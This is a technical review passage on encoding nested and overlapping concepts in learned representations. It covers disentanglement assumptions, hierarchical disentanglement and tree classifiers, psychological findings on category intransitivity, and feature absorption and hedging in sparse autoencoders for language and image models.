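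| Assumption | What has to be true | What it identifies | Evidence with correlated factors | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized support | every combination of separately possible values occurs | nothing by itself, but it excludes blends such as rotations | higher DCI than β-VAE on three image sets, but large losses at strong correlation | nested concepts; combinations too rare to appear in a batch |
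| Mechanistic independence, Type D | no pixel responds to two factors, and no factor splits into parts that change separate pixels | one block of latents per factor, blended freely inside | a proof that ignores frequencies | shadows and hidden objects; several properties of one object |
| Functional orthogonality with factorized support | factors push the image in perpendicular directions, and every combination occurs | each factor, up to order and rescaling | near-perfect recovery in many synthetic tests | factors with similar effects, such as two light sources |
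| Compositional training | swapping latents between images gives realistic images | no guarantee | DCI of about 0.80 with one to three strongly correlated pairs, on one image set | a generator that rejects rare combinations; an unsuitable mixing rule |
| Interventions | someone can hold one factor fixed while the others vary | the factor held fixed | the argument above; good results with image pairs, a related kind of data | factors nobody can set; interventions that fix two factors at once |

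## Nested and overlapping concepts

"Dog" and "animal" don't have factorized support, because nothing can be a dog without being an animal. Hairless dogs are rare, but about 73% of random batches of 64 photos contain at least one, whereas no batch of any size contains a dog that isn't an animal.

Rebalancing the collection doesn't help either. To make "dog" and "furry" independent, one can add hairless dogs until fur is equally common among dogs and among everything else. For "dog" and "animal", independence would require

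$$P(\text{dog and animal}) = P(\text{dog})\,P(\text{animal}).$$

The concepts "dog" and "animal" are independent only if $P(\text{dog and animal}) = P(\text{dog})\,P(\text{animal})$. Every dog is an animal, so the left side is $P(\text{dog})$, and the equation holds only if $P(\text{dog})=0$ or $P(\text{animal})=1$. In either case one of the two concepts never varies, because the collection contains no dogs or only animals.

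The Hausdorff criterion therefore penalises the correct latents in every batch. With exact yes-or-no latents for the two concepts, the photos occupy three of the four grid points, and the fourth is at distance 1 from the nearest photo. If training keeps the three kinds of photo at three different points, the criterion reaches zero only on a grid with one row and three columns. One latent then has three values and the other never changes, so "animal" no longer has its own latent.

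### Dependence that follows from the meanings

Computing the mutual information of two yes-or-no concepts normally requires knowing how often they occur together. For nested concepts, the two separate shares are enough. Let $d$ be the share of dogs, $p$ the share of animals, and $H(q)$ the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability $q$. All dogs are among the animals, so a fraction $d/p$ of the animals are dogs, and

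$$I(\text{dog};\text{animal}) = H(d) - p\,H(d/p).$$

With $d=0.2$ and $p=0.5$ this is 0.236 bits, the figure rounded to 0.24 earlier.

If 20% of the photos in a collection show dogs and 40% show something furry, the mutual information between "dog" and "furry" can be anywhere from 0 to 0.32 bits, depending on how many of the dogs are furry. If 20% show dogs and 50% show animals, the mutual information between "dog" and "animal" must be 0.236 bits, because every dog is an animal. It would fall to 0.03 bits if 90% of the photos showed animals and 20% still showed dogs, but it can't reach zero while both concepts vary across the photos.

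The 0.236 bits equal 0.164 nats, so FactorVAE with $\gamma=10$ would add 1.6 to the loss even when the latents are correct. The conditional penalty of Funke and colleagues adds nothing, because an exact "dog" latent is constant among photos with the same "dog" label, and a constant has no mutual information with any other variable.

### Three ways to encode "dog" and "animal"

A designer who knows that the concepts are nested can choose between three encodings.

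| Encoding | Photo of a dog | Photo of a cat | Photo of a teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dependent latents | dog 1, animal 1 | dog 0, animal 1 | dog 0, animal 0 |
| One latent per non-overlapping class | dog 1, other animal 0, neither 0 | dog 0, other animal 1, neither 0 | dog 0, other animal 0, neither 1 |
| "Animal" and "kind of animal" | animal 1, kind: dog | animal 1, kind: other | animal 0, kind has no value |

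Two dependent latents are the easiest to read, because each word has its own number, but they are redundant. Recording the two answers separately takes 1.722 bits per photo, while the three possible cases need only 1.485, and the difference is the mutual information. The pair also has a fourth state, a dog that isn't an animal, which is impossible but which a model can still produce. A person who corrects "dog" to yes in a concept bottleneck model may leave "animal" at no, and the model then computes its answer from an impossible description. Whether correcting "dog" should change "furry" was a matter of judgement, but the link between "dog" and "animal" is logical. Turning "dog" on must turn "animal" on, and turning "animal" off must turn "dog" off. Turning "dog" off or "animal" on leaves the other concept undetermined.

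With one latent per non-overlapping class, impossible descriptions disappear as long as exactly one latent is on. But "animal" is no longer a variable. A user can read it by adding "dog" and "other animal", or a hundred latents in a collection with a hundred species, but can't turn it on without choosing a species. Adding "poodle" splits "dog" into "poodle" and "other dog", so "dog" stops being a variable too. The latents also aren't independent, because when one is on the others are off.

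The "kind of animal" encoding has no redundancy. The "animal" latent takes 1 bit, and the kind latent takes 0.971 bits for the half of the photos that show an animal, for a total of 1.485 bits. But most networks need a number in every position, so the kind latent must hold some value for the teapot. If that is the value for "other animal", the latent becomes a plain "dog" latent again and the 0.236 bits of dependence return. If it is a special third value, the kind latent alone reveals whether the photo shows an animal, and the dependence rises to 1 bit. The encoding works only if the rest of the model ignores the kind latent when the photo shows no animal.

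### Factors that exist only for some inputs

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement*, built a method around latents that are sometimes absent. They compare their representation to a screen with sliders and buttons, where choosing "ship" reveals a slider for the ship's angle, and choosing "with jet" reveals another for the jet's length. In Spaceshapes, one of their test sets, every image shows a moon, a star or a ship at some horizontal and vertical position. Moons also have a phase, stars a sharpness and ships an angle. Some ships also have a jet, which has a length, so an image has three or four continuous factors.

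Their argument for such latents is partly that they need fewer bits. Suppose seven out of every eight images have one continuous factor and the remaining image has eight. A fixed-length list must reserve eight numbers for every image, which takes 256 bits at 32 bits per number. A list that grows only when needed takes 61 bits on average, including one bit to record which case applies.

The method learns the tree of factors without labels, in two stages. The first algorithm, MIMOSA, finds the tree:

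1. It trains an ordinary autoencoder to compress each image to a few numbers.
2. Around each image's point in the compressed space, it measures in how many directions the neighbouring points spread out. For ships with jets there are four, and for moons three.
3. It joins neighbouring points whose directions agree into pieces, merges similar pieces and discards small leftovers.
4. It makes a piece with more directions a child of the piece with fewer directions that it encloses. A ship with a very short jet looks almost like one without a jet, so the ships with jets border on those without.

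The second algorithm, COFHAE, trains an autoencoder in which the choices in the tree switch latents on and off. It penalises total correlation by shuffling, as FactorVAE does, but shuffles each latent only among the images where it is active. Shuffling over all images would assign jet lengths to images of moons, and the penalty would push the network to make jet length independent of whether there is a jet. The restricted penalty still assumes that the continuous factors are independent once the choices are known, a weaker assumption than full independence.

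To score the result, Ross and Doshi-Velez take each true factor $V$ and each latent $Z$ and measure how well each predicts the other:

$$R^2(V\leftrightarrow Z)=\sqrt{R^2(V\to Z)\,R^2(Z\to V)}.$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of variance that a prediction explains, with negative values counted as zero. The calculation uses only images in which both the factor and the latent exist. The final score, $R^4_c$, averages the best matches over all factors and equals 1 when every factor has a perfectly matching latent.

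The tests used Spaceshapes and eight artificial sets of line segments with nested breaks. MIMOSA found the correct tree in eight of the nine sets and typically 12 of the 14 nodes in the ninth. COFHAE had the highest score on all nine and was close to perfect on six. On one set of line segments, an ordinary total correlation penalty gave no clear improvement even when the network received the correct tree, while the restricted penalty brought it near the score of a fully supervised model. Several competing methods without a tree got worse as their independence penalties increased.

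$R^4_c$ is more lenient than a strict standard of one latent per concept. In the best run on Spaceshapes, the network had separate pairs of position latents for moons, stars and ships. "Horizontal position" therefore had three latents, and reading it required knowing the shape first. $R^4_c$ is designed to ignore such splits and gave this model 0.89, while a version that penalizes them gave 0.79. $R^4_c$ also allows one latent to match several concepts, so a single latent that follows the phase of moons and the sharpness of stars counts as a match for both.

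All nine data sets are synthetic. Noise is a serious problem for MIMOSA because random variation looks like extra directions. The branches are also unnamed, so someone still has to find out which one represents "ship".

### Trees of classes

When the names and the tree are known in advance, a classifier can build the nesting into its probabilities. Ordinary classifiers use a *softmax*, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1 and so treats the classes as mutually exclusive. That is wrong for "Norfolk terrier" and "dog". Redmon and Farhadi (2016), in *YOLO9000*, applied a separate softmax at each node of a tree, so that the model predicts only how probable each child is given its parent. Multiplying down the path gives, for example,

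$$P(\text{dog}) = P(\text{animal})\times P(\text{dog}\mid\text{animal}).$$

The product can never exceed $P(\text{animal})$, so "dog but not animal" has probability zero by construction. This expresses the "kind of animal" encoding as probabilities. Adding the general concepts raised the number of classes from 1,000 to 1,369, and accuracy on the original classes fell only from 72.9% to 71.9%. If the model can't identify the breed, it can still give "dog" a high probability.

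*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) takes a similar approach to concept bottleneck models. It starts from CLIP, a pretrained network that places images and texts in a common space, and groups classes whose images lie close together. A language model then names the groups and proposes concepts such as "whisker pads", and a selection step gives each node of the resulting tree its own short list of concepts. To recognise a cat, the model first uses "facial markings" and "fur texture" to choose "animal" over "vehicle", then "whisker pads" and "pointed ears" to choose "domesticated", and finally tells cats from dogs and horses. In the same example, a flat bottleneck also used "vehicle body paint" for the cat. The tree organises the classes, but the concepts within each node are still a flat list. A nested pair such as "animal" and "dog" therefore doesn't get two concept latents, because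 "animal" is a branch named once the classes have been grouped.

Wang and Paschke argue that the tree resists leakage, and test this with meaningless concepts made of random dictionary words. A model that classifies well with those must be using information unrelated to the concepts' names. According to their Proposition 4.1, if classes are linearly separable in a $d$-dimensional space, a flat bottleneck preserves the separation once it has on the order of $d$ random concepts. A tree with $m$ decision nodes needs on the order of $m\times d$, because each node needs its own set.

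The flat half is easy to see, because $d$ measurements in different directions completely determine a point in $d$ dimensions. The tree half has only an informal argument, and its stated minimum is doubtful because separating animals from vehicles may take only a few directions. The experiments on ten classes of small photos used $d=512$ and four nodes.

| Random concepts in total | Accuracy, flat bottleneck | Accuracy, tree with four nodes |
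|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.0% | 41.9% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| 256 | 92.3% | 88.9% |
| 512 | 92.6% | 90.4% |

The tree with 64 random concepts has about 16 per node and performs about as well as a flat model with 16. The protection therefore comes from using few concepts per decision, and it weakens as the number of concepts grows. With 512 meaningless concepts the tree reaches 90.4%, compared with 91.6% for 60 meaningful ones.

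The proposition also does not establish whether a single concept's latent carries surplus information, the definition of leakage in the section on labelled concepts. Each concept's value is still a similarity between an image and a phrase. When the model correctly recognised the weightlifting move "clean and jerk", one of the most active concepts at its first decision was "child-sized cleaning tool", presumably because of the word "clean".

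With meaningful concepts, the tree roughly matched flat models on all five main image sets while using far fewer concepts per class, for example 7 instead of 58 on the ten-class set. The tree has to be suitable, since grouping the classes at random lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with ten classes and by 11 points with 200. Wang and Paschke concede that a fixed tree is a strong assumption where categories overlap.

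### Concepts with several parents

Redmon and Farhadi took their tree from WordNet, a database of word meanings linked by relations such as "is a kind of". They had to alter it because a concept in WordNet can have several parents. For example, "dog" is a kind of both "canine" and "domestic animal". *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (2025) likewise describes WordNet 3.1 as a network with a single top node in which paths can split and rejoin. When a concept had several paths to the top, Redmon and Farhadi kept the one that added the fewest new links to their tree. The MIMOSA algorithm also deletes links, keeping only the closest parent when it finds several.

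Suppose the tree keeps "canine" as the parent of "dog" and leaves "domestic animal" on another branch. For a photo that clearly shows a dog, the model must then give "domestic animal" a probability near zero, because the branches exclude each other. Restoring the second link creates another problem, because both paths must lead to the same number:

$$P(\text{canine})\,P(\text{dog}\mid\text{canine}) = P(\text{domestic})\,P(\text{dog}\mid\text{domestic}).$$

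Two separate softmaxes don't ensure this. For the same photo, one path might give $0.9\times0.8=0.72$ and the other $0.6\times0.5=0.30$. The "kind" encoding has the same problem, since "dog" would have to be a value of both "kind of canine" and "kind of domestic animal". Separate yes-or-no latents handle multiple parents best. They need only the rule that no concept scores higher than any of its parents, but the latents are then dependent, which independence penalties discourage.

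### Chairs that are not furniture

Even that rule assumes that people apply the general word to everything they call by the specific one. Hampton (1982) tested this in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories* by asking British students whether particular objects belonged to a category such as "chair", whether chairs were a kind of furniture, and whether the objects were furniture. Of the 20 students who agreed that chairs are furniture, 10 said a car seat is a chair but not furniture, and 8 said it is both. In a second experiment, all 22 students agreed that dogs are a kind of pet, but 12 said a husky in a sled team is a dog and not a pet.

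Such answers made up 22% of the relevant cases in the first experiment and 21% in the second. Hampton picked the objects to produce this pattern and aimed for 25%, so these figures don't measure how common it is in everyday use. The pattern was consistent, though, since in most categories the answers clustered on the same objects. Ambiguous words explain only part of it. A student might call a car headlight a "lamp" in a different sense from the lamps that are furniture, but then those who stick to the furniture sense should deny that the headlight is a lamp. In the 44 objects that Hampton checked, about as many of the remaining answers accepted both categories as rejected both, so ambiguity can account for at most about half of the objects.

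Hampton's explanation is that people hear "chairs are furniture" as "chairs are typically furniture". They judge by similarity, which isn't transitive. Chairs and furniture might share "has legs" and "is found in homes", while car seats and chairs share "has a back" and "is sat upon". A car seat then has enough in common with chairs to count as one, but few of the features that make a chair furniture. When students saw the counterexamples and rated the general statements again, their answers didn't change. Hampton expects that most people would say no if asked whether *all* chairs are furniture.

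A tree of latents can't reproduce these judgements. Eighteen of the 20 students called the car seat a chair and at most 10 called it furniture, so a model trained on their answers should give "chair" about 0.9 and "furniture" no more than 0.5, but in a tree "furniture" can't score lower than "chair". A designer can keep the tree by defining the words strictly, but labels from ordinary annotators will contradict it. Two dependent latents can fit the labels if the model doesn't require the parent to score at least as high as the child. The pair "dog" and "animal" is probably safe to nest, because its nesting rests more on biology than on typical use, but a list of everyday concepts will contain many pairs like "chair" and "furniture".

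People also combine categories in ways that violate logic. Hampton (2012), in *Thinking intuitively*, reviews an experiment in which people did not judge chess to be a sport but did judge it to be "a sport which is a game". Many more people called a mushroom "a fruit or a vegetable" than called it a vegetable, although nobody thought it was a fruit. Hampton found that people accept items into such "or" categories sometimes more and sometimes less often than the logical rule implies, so no simple correction would repair it. *Overextension in Verb Conjunctions* reports a strong effect like the chess example for verbs. If a model has latents for "sport" and "game" and combines them with a logical "and", the combined score can't exceed the lower of the two, so it can't match people's judgments about chess. A separate latent for the combination could match them, but in a tree it would sit below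 "sport" and, for chess, score higher than its parent.

### Family resemblance and the basic level

"Game" is also the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a concept whose members share no single feature. Board games, ball games and solitary games resemble each other the way family members do, with different features shared by different games. In 1975 Rosch and Mervis proposed family resemblance as an alternative to defining features. In their experiments with artificial categories, people learned and recognised items more easily when the items resembled others in their category and had little in common with items in competing categories.

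A concept can have its own latent even if its members share no common feature. Suppose an item belongs to a category when it has at least two of the features A, B and C. Items with only A and B, only B and C, or only A and C all belong, but no feature is common to all of them. A latent can still classify every item correctly by adding up the three features and comparing the sum with a threshold. However, in a tree where each node passes its features down to its children, this category would have no features to pass on.

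Some levels of a tree are also more natural than others. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argue that people form categories because attributes don't occur independently. Creatures with feathers, for example, are more likely than creatures with fur to have wings. If every combination of attributes were equally common, one way of dividing things up would be as good as another. The independence assumption therefore removes the structure that, on their account, concepts follow.

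"Basic Objects in Natural Categories" (Rosch et al., 1976) describes a study in which 200 students listed attributes of 90 kinds of object. Each name was given to 20 students, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. "Furniture" had 3 attributes, "table", "lamp" and "chair" had 9.0 on average, and narrower kinds such as "kitchen chair" averaged 10.3. The *basic level* is the most general level at which members share many attributes, which here is the level of "chair". This suggests that a latent for "chair" has plenty of common features to respond to, whereas a latent for "furniture" may have to be little more than a list of the kinds below it. For the general categories of man-made things and fruit, most of the few attributes listed were functions, which a photo shows less directly than shapes or parts.

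The study can't show that everyday categories form trees, because the researchers kept only objects for which five judges named the same single parent category, and they dropped "food" because it cuts across too many others. For living things, the students' basic level was "tree", "fish" and "bird", one step above the "maple", "trout" and "sparrow" the researchers had expected. The researchers suggest that a fish expert might list enough attributes specific to trout to move the level down. If so, a fixed tree with one preferred level of detail would suit some users better than others, even where they all agree on which concept contains which.

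## Nested concepts in sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far shape a model's latents during training. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead takes a network that already exists, such as a language model, and rewrites its internal state as a combination of a few active latents chosen from thousands or millions. If $x$ is the internal state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, the SAE computes

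$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. Each latent $f_i$ has a *decoder direction*, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $\hat x$ adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by the latent's value. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which penalizes each active latent in proportion to its value. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that a network could lower this term without increasing the reconstruction error by lengthening the directions and shrinking the values, so the usual design fixes the length of every direction at 1. TopK designs instead drop the sparsity term and keep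 only the $k$ largest values.

This loss needs no labels and does not reward latents for being independent. The hope that it would still yield one latent per concept rests on the hypotheses that networks represent concepts as directions and that only a few of the many concepts are present in any one input. Sparsity can then distinguish the right axes from rotated ones, which an independence penalty could not. If an input contains one concept, a latent along that concept's direction incurs a sparsity penalty of 1. Latents along the sum and difference of two concepts' directions would both have to be active at 0.71, for a total penalty of 1.41.

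In simple cases, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn one latent per concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, built artificial inputs from four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One direction was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each, independently. An SAE with four latents recovered all four directions perfectly.

### The arithmetic of absorption

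Suppose a network adds a unit vector $a$ to its state whenever a photo shows an animal, and a perpendicular unit vector $d$ whenever the animal is a dog. The state is then $a$ for a cat and $a+d$ for a dog. Of the photos, 20% show dogs and 30% show other animals.

| Decoder directions | Active latents for a cat | Active latents for a dog | Average sparsity cost per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animal": $a$; "dog": $d$ | animal 1 | animal 1, dog 1 (cost 2) | 0.70 |
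| "animal": $a$; "dog": $(a+d)/\sqrt2$ | animal 1 | dog 1.41 (cost 1.41) | 0.58 |

Both sets of latents reconstruct every photo exactly, so training pushes toward the set with the lower sparsity penalty. In that set, the "animal" latent must stay off for dogs. The encoder does this by measuring the state along $a-d$, which gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, so the latent now means "animal except dog". This is called *absorption*, because the "dog" latent has absorbed the "animal" direction. The result matches the earlier encoding with one latent per non-overlapping class, except that nobody chose it and the latent for the remaining animals looks like a latent for all animals.

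Training can reach this solution gradually, because each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues proved this with an encoder direction $a-\delta d$ for "animal" and a decoder direction $d+\delta a$ for "dog". The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the sparsity penalty for a dog photo is $2-\delta$. Their proof allows directions of any length. With lengths fixed at 1, the penalty is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls as $\delta$ increases.

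When Chanin and colleagues changed their artificial data so that one concept appeared only together with another, the SAE showed the predicted absorption, and the other two latents stayed correct. Absorption doesn't require strict nesting. In a variant where the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent had the value 1.00 when its concept appeared alone and 0.67 when both were present. "Dog" and "furry", which go together in 90% of dog photos, could show a milder version of the same distortion.

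### First letters in a language model

Testing for absorption in a real language model requires a general concept whose correct label is known for every input. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word, which can be read from its spelling. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so the concept of that word is nested inside the concept of starting with S. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the model's internal state at that word. As a benchmark, they trained one *linear probe* per letter, a simple classifier that detects the letter from the whole state. They then compared each probe with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to it, across hundreds of published SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

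None of the SAEs matched the probes. In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect classifier scores 1). But it was inactive on the word "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, was active instead. Latent 1085's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as latent 6510's, but latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect, so the model was using the "starts with S" part that latent 1085 had absorbed.

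To count such cases, they took words that the probe classified correctly but every latent for the letter missed. A word counted as absorbed if one latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including some for two other language models, and was more common in SAEs with more latents or fewer active ones. The count is probably too low, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the letter's main latent is only weakened. The method also can't cover layers after the 17th, because by then the model has copied the letter to another position.

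Absorption also affects more ordinary concepts than first letters. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of different sizes on a model of children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent responded to "she", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. Someone who read the larger SAE would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as female. Similarly, a monitor that relies on a latent for deception would miss a type of deception that another latent had absorbed.

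### What changes with the number of latents

Absorption is one of several distortions that depend on the size of an SAE.

| Distortion | Example | Main cause | Worse with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | latents for commas, periods and question marks replace one for punctuation | sparsity term | more latents |
| Composition | a latent for red triangles replaces latents for "red" and "triangle" | sparsity term | more latents |
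| Absorption | the "animal" latent stays off for dogs | sparsity term | more latents |
| Hedging | the "animal" latent contains some of "dog" | reconstruction error | fewer latents |

*Splitting* can be harmless. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. A user who finds both can combine them. To detect splits, they trained a classifier on one latent, then two, and so on, and counted a split when an additional latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. *Tree SAE* (2026) still follows this procedure.

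*Composition*, in which an SAE merges concepts into one latent, can happen even when the concepts are independent, if the SAE has latents to spare. With three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every coloured shape, but two must be active each time, giving a sparsity penalty of 2. With nine latents, one per combination, the penalty is 1.41.

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs of some size find *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete list of concepts that can't be divided further. They used eight SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma-2-2B. They added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones, counting a latent as new if the reconstruction improved and as a duplicate if it got worse. Similarity between decoder directions predicted the outcome fairly well. By that criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest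 SAE were new compared with the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smallest SAE was incomplete.

They then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents, which forced it to describe each latent as a sum of about four simpler ones. The parts of a latent for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E. Given only a latent's parts, a language model picked the latent's description from five options in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition leaves out a lot. Even so, many latents of the large SAE are clearly combinations. Leask and colleagues conclude that users should choose an SAE size that suits their task, much as Rosch's fish expert might prefer more specific categories.

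### Hedging when latents are scarce

Reducing the number of latents makes absorption less common but causes a different error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named *hedging*. Suppose an SAE has only one latent for the photo collection, with a single direction $l=a\cos\theta+d\sin\theta$ for both encoder and decoder. Leaving out the constant terms, its average reconstruction error is

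$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta+0.2\,(1-\sin2\theta).$$

A pure "animal" latent has $\theta=0$ and an error of 0.2, all from dogs. The error reaches its minimum of 0.1 at $\tan\theta=\tfrac12$, so the best single latent points along $2a+d$. Its value is 0.89 for cats and 1.34 for dogs. It is active for every animal, so it classifies correctly, but raising it by hand would also make the network's state more dog-like. Increasing the sparsity penalty doesn't help, because this latent is active on the same photos as the pure one.

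Hedging, unlike full absorption, requires only that concepts be correlated. In artificial data, a single latent learned some of a positively correlated concept along with its own when the sparsity penalty was weak. When the other concept was anti-correlated, the latent learned a negative amount of it regardless of the penalty. An SAE with a latent available for each concept learned the correct directions in both cases, despite moderate correlation.

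To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside a copy without the extra latents. If the old latents' decoder directions moved more along the new latents' directions than along random ones, that would suggest the old latents had contained part of what the new ones learned. This happened at every size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the effect was by far the largest at 4,096 and below. In one case, the old latent that lost the most to a new latent for style sheets in web pages was one for the web-page attribute that links to such files. The researchers expect hedging in nearly all language-model SAEs, since even very large ones seem to miss concepts.

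### Where language models put general and specific concepts

These distortions could come from either the SAE or the network it describes. Park, Choe and colleagues studied how language models arrange nested concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025). According to the summary in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), general and specific concepts tend to lie in perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level, such as kinds of animal, form the corners of a shape and may overlap. In the example, $a$ and $d$ are perpendicular, so replacing "dog" with "cat" need not change how strongly the state points towards "animal". Park and colleagues also argue that the standard training loss for predicting words encourages this arrangement.

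The geometry fits the assumption in the absorption arithmetic, so the distortion can arise even when the network keeps "animal" and "dog" separate. But the evidence is limited. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method covers only concepts that the model writes as a single word or word piece, so it can't test whether the model places "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". The paper also notes that the method applies to the *unembedding* layer, the final table that turns internal states into word scores, while most SAEs are trained on earlier layers.

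### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues proposed the *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders the latents and requires the first few to reconstruct the state on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full list:

$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\|x-\hat x_m\|^2,$$

where $\hat x_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal M$ is the list of group sizes. Suppose "animal" is the only latent in the first group. If it stays off for a dog, that group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is $\|a+d\|^2=2$. If it is on, the error is 1. Absorption now costs an extra 1 for every dog, while the saving from sparsity is multiplied by $\lambda$, which was 0.00003 in Chanin and colleagues' main artificial experiment.

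On artificial data with a tree of concepts, an ordinary SAE turned a parent's latent off whenever a child's was on, while the Matryoshka SAE kept it on and recovered nearly the true directions. On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues report that the Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption, less composition and better results when classifiers were trained on the latents to detect concepts, but slightly worse reconstruction.

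The first group is a very small SAE, however, so it hedges. Its best single latent is the mixture $2a+d$ above, and Chanin and colleagues argue in the hedging study that Matryoshka training trades absorption for hedging. Since hedging adds some of "dog" to the encoder's "animal" direction and absorption subtracts some, the two errors can cancel. The researchers gave each group's loss its own weight. In artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group produced almost perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs whose weights were multiplied by about 0.75 at each step towards the smaller groups beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on most measures. One measure of removing unwanted concepts improved with higher weights, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. No single weight can balance every pair of concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation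 of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested groups don't ensure that the same useful latents reappear in each training run.

### Matching pursuit

Costa and colleagues changed the encoder instead. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents at once, and their MP-SAE chooses them one at a time with an older algorithm called matching pursuit:

1. Start with the whole state as the *residual*, the part still to be explained.
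2. Find the decoder direction most similar to the residual.
3. Set that latent to the size of the match and subtract its contribution.
4. Repeat with what is left, for a fixed number of steps.

After each subtraction, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just chosen. If the algorithm picks $a$ first for a dog, only $d$ remains, so the next latent only has to represent what is specific to dogs. On artificial trees of concepts, MP-SAE was the only method tested that both preserved the overlap between concepts at the same level and kept different levels perpendicular. Each additional step can only lower the reconstruction error, so users can choose the number of latents after training.

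These tests concern directions, though, and the algorithm doesn't by itself keep the "animal" latent on. If the dictionary contains $a$ and $(a+d)/\sqrt2$, the combined direction matches a dog better than $a$ does (1.41 against 1). The algorithm picks the combined direction first, which leaves no residual, so the "animal" latent stays off.

### Do the learned hierarchies make sense?

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compares these remedies on images. It first lists seven requirements for a hierarchy, each with a measure that needs no human labels.

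| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each latent represents an understandable concept | similarity of the images that activate it |
| A child is more specific than its parent | whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Children of one parent are related | similarity between the siblings' most typical images |
| If the child is on, the parent is on | how often this holds |
| The parent is at least as active as the child | how often this holds when both are on |
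| An active parent usually has an active child | how often this holds |
| Parent and child rise and fall together | rank correlation between the parent's value and its most active child's |

A parent must be at least as active as its child overall, but not on every image. For example, a network may have higher confidence that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. As a check, ImageNet's human-made tree of image classes scored high on the measures for the first three requirements, and the child was more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs.

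They trained six kinds of SAE, nearly all with 6,144 latents, on the internal states of three image-processing networks. Only one kind, H-SAE, has a built-in tree, with 361 parents that each have 16 children. For the others, they linked a parent to a child if the parent was on for at least 90% of the child's activity, so a latent could have several parents. The table shows results for the image network CLIP. "Coherence" is the first measure above, and "overlap" is the number of images where two siblings are both on, divided by the number where at least one is on.

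| Method | Latents in the hierarchy | At the third level or deeper | Coherence | Overlap between siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 2,120 | 80 | 0.616 | 0.024 |
| EWG-SAE (separate groups with different sparsity) | 974 | 3 | 0.530 | 0.008 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 2 | 0.455 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity limits | 3,341 | 1,147 | 0.598 | 0.320 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 | near chance | 0.000 |
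| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The standard SAE already contained sensible groupings, but its parents and children were inconsistent in strength. Bussmann and colleagues' design, with nested dictionary sizes, mostly learned vague, general latents whose children were no more specific than their parents. H-SAE's parents were usually *more* specific than their children, many of which had no recognisable meaning. A built-in tree therefore guaranteed that parents and children were linked, but not that the links made sense.

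Matching pursuit reconstructed the states best, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained compared with 11% for the standard SAE. But its latents were too rarely on together to build a hierarchy from them. When Grandien and colleagues linked latents by a different similarity measure, the parent was on for only 12% of the child's activity, as the dog example would suggest.

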